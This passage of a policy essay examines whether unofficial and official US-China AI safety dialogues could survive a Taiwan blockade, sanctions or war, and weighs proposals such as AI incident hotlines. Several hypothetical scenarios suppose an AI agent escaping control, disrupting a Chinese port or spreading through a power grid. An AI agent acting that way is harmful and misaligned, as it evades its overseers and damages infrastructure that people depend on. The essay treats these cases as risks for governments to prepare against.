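A scientist who presents published safety research should therefore be safe. It is less clear whether scientists could share unpublished work on hacking. As 荣 notes, the draft prohibits exporting AI technology for generating malicious code and restricts exporting that for finding software vulnerabilities. Scientists would struggle to set the hacking threshold that IDAIS proposed in London without discussing how to measure hacking ability. But a cautious university might decide that an unpublished test method counts as controlled technology, especially during a crisis.

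American law puts fewer limits on conversation. Export rules treat giving a foreigner controlled technology as an export, but they exempt published research. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu, whose head had signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing, on a list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. The listing did not forbid talking to Zhipu's staff. Under full blocking sanctions, an American organiser would need a licence even to pay a listed laboratory for a conference hall. Xiao notes that Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies in 2026, after American accusations that they had copied capabilities from American models.

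Organisations often restrict contact more than the law requires. In May 2019, about two weeks after Washington blacklisted Huawei, the engineering society IEEE stopped the company's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, once the Commerce Department clarified the rules. In a blockade, clarification would probably take longer, and a meeting can easily be delayed while lawyers wait for an answer.

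### After a political shock

The scientists' dialogues would probably survive another crisis like the one over Pelosi's visit. China's eight countermeasures of August 2022 applied to particular government talks, not academic meetings. A Chinese university might postpone a meeting until it knew what the leadership wanted, but funding and the law would hardly change, and participants could still write to each other. IDAIS meetings have been about five to ten months apart, so outsiders might not notice a short postponement.

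Official talks are more vulnerable. China could suspend the AI dialogue in response to an arms sale, as it did with arms control talks in July 2024. Being part of the trade consultations might protect the AI dialogue, since Beijing has its own reasons to continue them.

The planned channel for AI incidents could also fail without anyone suspending it. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how this happened to the defence hotline in 2022. China did not formally suspend the hotline, but it cancelled related military talks, and the hotline became practically unusable. Scientists who rely on officials to receive their reports could have the same problem, because the officials would still be in their posts but would have good reason not to answer.

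### A meeting due six weeks into a blockade

Suppose 24 AI scientists have arranged to meet in Singapore, and the Chinese navy closes Taiwan's ports six weeks before the meeting starts. Ten are coming from China, eight from the United States and six from other countries. Three of the Chinese and three of the Americans work for AI companies.

In the first week, the American organiser writes to the Chinese co-chair, who replies that the university is waiting for guidance. Nobody has refused the trip, but officials risk very little by delaying it and could get into trouble for approving it if it later looks like a mistake.

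In the second week, the United States imposes sanctions on several Chinese companies and a laboratory. The organiser's lawyers check every participant's employer, and all six company scientists withdraw. In the third and fourth weeks, the seven remaining Chinese scientists apply for permission to leave China, and four get it. Flights are a smaller problem because the usual route from Beijing to Singapore does not cross the Taiwan Strait. The organiser's bank delays refunding the Chinese participants' air fares, but a Singaporean host could pay the fares instead.

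By the fifth week the group is down to 15 people: four Chinese, five American and six from elsewhere. They could meet in person or hold a video call. Video calls across the Pacific are routine in calmer times. In April 2026, Xue Lan and another Chinese academic, Zeng Yi, joined a panel on Capitol Hill by video (Wong, 2026, *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*). A call would remove the need to travel, but the Chinese participants would still need approval and would have to assume that someone was recording them.

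Suppose that software controlling cranes in a Chinese port fails in the fifth week, and Beijing suspects an American AI agent. The 15 scientists could explain how an agent might escape control by accident, but not whether one had, because the people who might know work for the companies that withdrew. The Chinese scientists' report would go through their universities to a ministry, while the officials deciding how to respond would probably be in the military or close to Xi. The report might reach those officials in the seventh or eighth week, if at all.

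The meeting would have kept people in contact, but it probably would not have influenced the response to the port failure. The two co-chairs might have done better to exchange a few messages on the day of the failure, as Doty and Millionshchikov could by cable in the 1960s. A Chinese co-chair would take a considerable risk by writing to an American without permission during a blockade, and so should ask for permission before a blockade starts.

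Unlike the Cuban missile crisis, a blockade could also last for months, which would give the scientists time for a second attempt. Both governments might begin looking for deniable ways to explore a settlement. Johnson used the Pugwash contact with Hanoi in 1967 for much the same reason. Officials might therefore be most willing to listen when it is hardest for scientists to meet.

### During fighting

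If American and Chinese forces were fighting, Chinese universities would almost certainly forbid their staff to meet Americans. American universities and companies would probably do the same, even if the law didn't require it. If Congress declared war, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 would make it illegal to do business with people in China without a licence. A scientist on either side who wrote to an old colleague could come under suspicion of spying.

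The earlier cases offer little guidance because none involved fighting between the two countries whose scientists were talking. The nearest example is the Hiroshima programme of 2025, which listed a Russian expert and a former Ukrainian minister on the same panel nearly four years after the full-scale invasion. If both attended, their meeting shows that people from warring countries can meet again, but not that they can meet soon enough to affect the fighting.

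Scientists from third countries would have the best chance of carrying a message. In 1967 two Frenchmen could deal with Hanoi while American aircraft were bombing it, but even they needed an old friendship with Ho Chi Minh and help from Washington. Canadian and British scientists, who play a large part in IDAIS, are from countries allied with the United States and might not seem neutral to Beijing. A Singaporean or Swiss scientist who knew both sides would be better placed, but would still need an official in each capital who was willing to talk to them.

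### Why a dozen dialogues may not mean a dozen chances

Concordia AI counts twelve series of unofficial AI talks between China and the West, according to Kimmel. If one series stopped, another could continue, unless the same decision stopped them all.

If two channels each have an even chance of surviving a crisis and fail independently, both fail one time in four, so there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one survives. If both depend entirely on the same permission, they survive or fail together, and the chance is 50 per cent, the same as with one channel.

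The real situation is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that Beijing allows unofficial talks at all, and each channel then has a five in six chance of getting past its other problems. Each channel still has an even chance of surviving overall. The chance that at least one survives is 58 per cent with two channels and just under 60 per cent with twelve. Adding more channels cannot raise it above 60 per cent, because they all need Beijing's permission. If all twelve were independent, the chance would be over 99.9 per cent.

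In a political shock, Chinese bodies could make their own decisions. A university might postpone a meeting while the party's International Department, which co-hosts the Asia Society's dialogue, held one. In a blockade, China's leadership seems much more likely to give them all a single instruction. Several series also share participants, many of them from Tsinghua, so a ban on those people's travel would affect all of those series. US sanctions on a university that supplies many of the Chinese participants could have a similar effect.

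A thirteenth series with the same participants would therefore help very little. A series with different Chinese institutions and a different funder would help more, especially if it could continue without anyone leaving China.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

The Cold War channels dealt with weapons that governments owned. When Moscow wanted an expert at the 1967 talks, it could send a general who helped run Soviet weapons programmes. But companies know the most about the strongest AI models, as Singer (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both the American and Chinese governments, the people who know how to test models often lack authority. It counts at least ten American agencies with some part in governing advanced AI, but none clearly in charge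 of testing models or of diplomacy about them. A scientist with an urgent warning might not know which agency to call.

Private ownership also has an advantage. Anyone can download and examine many of the best Chinese models, so American scientists can learn a good deal about the models' dangers without a meeting or a visa, which they could not do with Soviet warheads.

Military use of AI would make the dialogues even harder to sustain. The superpowers did not use nuclear weapons in any Cold War crisis, but the United States and China would probably both use AI from the first day of a war over Taiwan. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, targeting and command among AI's military uses. During a war, an honest conversation about how AI systems fail could help the enemy.

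Some Americans value the talks partly for this kind of information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, who argued that without dialogue Washington would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but Chinese security officials can also read it, and it may make them warier of the talks. Still, Beijing has its own reason to want some contact, since China warned in a 2021 position paper, which Lonergan cites, that military AI could cause strategic miscalculation and escalation.

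Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a crisis there would be partly about AI. The Berlin and Cuban crises, by contrast, did not threaten either side's uranium supply. A blockade could cut American AI companies off from their most important supplier, and Chinese participants in any AI talks would have even more reason to bring up export controls. Singer says the 2024 Geneva meeting went badly partly because the Chinese delegation wanted to discuss lifting those controls, while the Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks. A chip shortage might slow the development of new models and reduce the chance of an accident with one of them, though existing models would keep running.

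Scientists from third countries are at least as useful in the AI dialogues as they were in Pugwash, because AI research is international and Singapore already hosts its own exchange.

The most helpful difference is that both governments fear criminals and terrorists. American and Soviet physicists discussed weapons that their countries had aimed at each other, whereas AI scientists can work on a danger that comes from neither government. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries and found overlap in how they saw AI's risks and how they proposed to govern it. But during a blockade, a government under cyberattack might be unable to tell whether the attacker was a criminal or the other side's military. Together, these differences probably make the AI dialogues easier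 to hold in normal times than the nuclear talks were, but harder to keep going once a blockade has started.

### The optimists and the sceptics

Several Chinese writers are among the optimists. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (2024) argue that scientists can make talks less political by concentrating on tests and technical standards. They also note that most participants in the unofficial AI talks were foreign policy and military people. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, said in September 2026 that the two countries were increasingly looking for ways to stop friction in one area from disrupting the rest. His colleague Zhou Bo welcomed any conversation: "As long as China and the US are talking, that's a good thing" (both quoted in China Daily, *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks*, 2026).

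Three American researchers, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, also came home encouraged from a visit to China in the spring of 2026. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), they concluded that there was a basis for structured talks on the danger of losing control of AI. Some evidence also suggests that earlier unofficial talks led to official ones. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, published by Tech Policy Press, credits the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with helping to prepare the Geneva meeting of 2024.

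People who have negotiated with China are less hopeful. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety to rate twelve possible topics for a government dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and using AI to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The sample was very small, with thirteen people from one researcher's contacts, and Kimmel asked about dialogue in general, not about a crisis. Still, the former officials had watched earlier talks fail, and a Taiwan crisis would be unlikely to improve the chances of progress.

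Kimmel also describes a harsher view among American hawks, who say that both governments may want to talk without doing anything, since a dialogue makes them look responsible and requires little of them. If the hawks are right, the talks might resume quickly after a political shock, but losing them would not matter much.

Chinese sceptics worry instead that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, gave this warning in 2026, according to Thorbecke. Xiao supports the talks but finds it contradictory that Washington wants to discuss shared dangers while expanding sanctions and export controls. Xiao considers the main obstacles political rather than technical.

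The former officials' experience suggests that the talks might not survive a blockade. The optimists make a good case that the talks are worth having, but that is not evidence that they would survive.

### Proposals to strengthen the channels

A fixed schedule mainly protects Chinese approval, because a Chinese host needs a reason to cancel a meeting held every spring but has to justify holding a special one. In the Singapore example, however, the fixed date did not help the scientists who could not get permission to leave.

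Many writers recommend a narrow agenda, which makes approval and legal permission easier to get. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit the official talks to shared technical dangers and exclude export controls. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that cooperation on civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease also began with limited, practical steps. A group that discusses only published methods for testing models runs little risk of breaking either country's export rules. But if it avoids everything sensitive, officials may have no reason to listen to it in a crisis.

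In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) suggest meeting in a neutral country such as Singapore or Switzerland and inviting people from several countries. This protects the venue and makes the meeting look less like a negotiation between rivals. They also advise organisers to find funders that neither side considers partisan, and warn that participants' careers could suffer if people at home accuse them of helping an adversary. A Swiss or Singaporean organiser might be able to pay a Chinese institution when an American one could not, but it cannot give a Chinese scientist permission to leave China.

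Exemptions agreed before a crisis would keep the dialogues legal and, if Beijing took part, preserve Chinese approval for them. The NAS exempted its arms control talks when it suspended other meetings with the Soviets in 1980. Washington could prepare a general licence allowing AI safety meetings to continue under new sanctions, as the Treasury did for some academic exchanges with Iran in 2014. China could state in its final export list that talks about safety testing do not count as exporting technology. Its commerce ministry was inviting comments on the draft in October, according to Global Times.

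Beijing might be reluctant to promise publicly that any dialogue would continue after a provocation over Taiwan, because such a promise would weaken its threat to suspend talks. It might accept a private understanding more easily, but the Americans would not know whether to trust it until a crisis occurred.

IAPS has proposed two arrangements for governments. Under Godek and Elmgren's plan, officials would meet regularly to agree on definitions, share information about risks, set up procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents afterwards. Subgroups would include technical officials and company representatives. This would help with the sixth need, because an official who had worked with the experts for two years would be more likely to take their call.

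Elmgren and Koh propose a separate channel for urgent AI incidents. A call on the existing defence hotline requires 48 hours' notice, which is too slow if an AI agent is spreading through another country's power grid. They would put the new channel in civilian agencies, such as the State Department and its Chinese counterpart, because governments are quick to suspend military contacts. Staff on both sides would exchange routine messages to learn the procedure and get to know each other.

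Their channel would not handle clearly hostile incidents that either side blamed on the other's government. This keeps the agenda narrow, but during a blockade Beijing might blame Washington for almost any serious failure in a Chinese network, and so exclude it from the channel. The channel would be most useful in the first few hours, before either government had decided whom to blame. During that time, an American official could say that a company had lost control of a model and explain how to recognise it.

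Kelly and colleagues, who wrote about the planned incident line, are on the staff of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). IST is also developing CATALINK, a communications system meant to keep working during a conflict. CATALINK would protect the means of sending messages, but it would not ensure a reply. In 2001 Prueher had working telephone numbers, and nobody answered his calls.

Most of these proposals put off choosing an official until a crisis has begun. Sun and Zhou suggest the simplest remedy, that the two countries name the responsible departments in advance and agree on when one should contact the other. The scientists could do something similar on a smaller scale if each co-chair asked now for permission to send one message in the first week of a crisis, and found out which official would read the reply.
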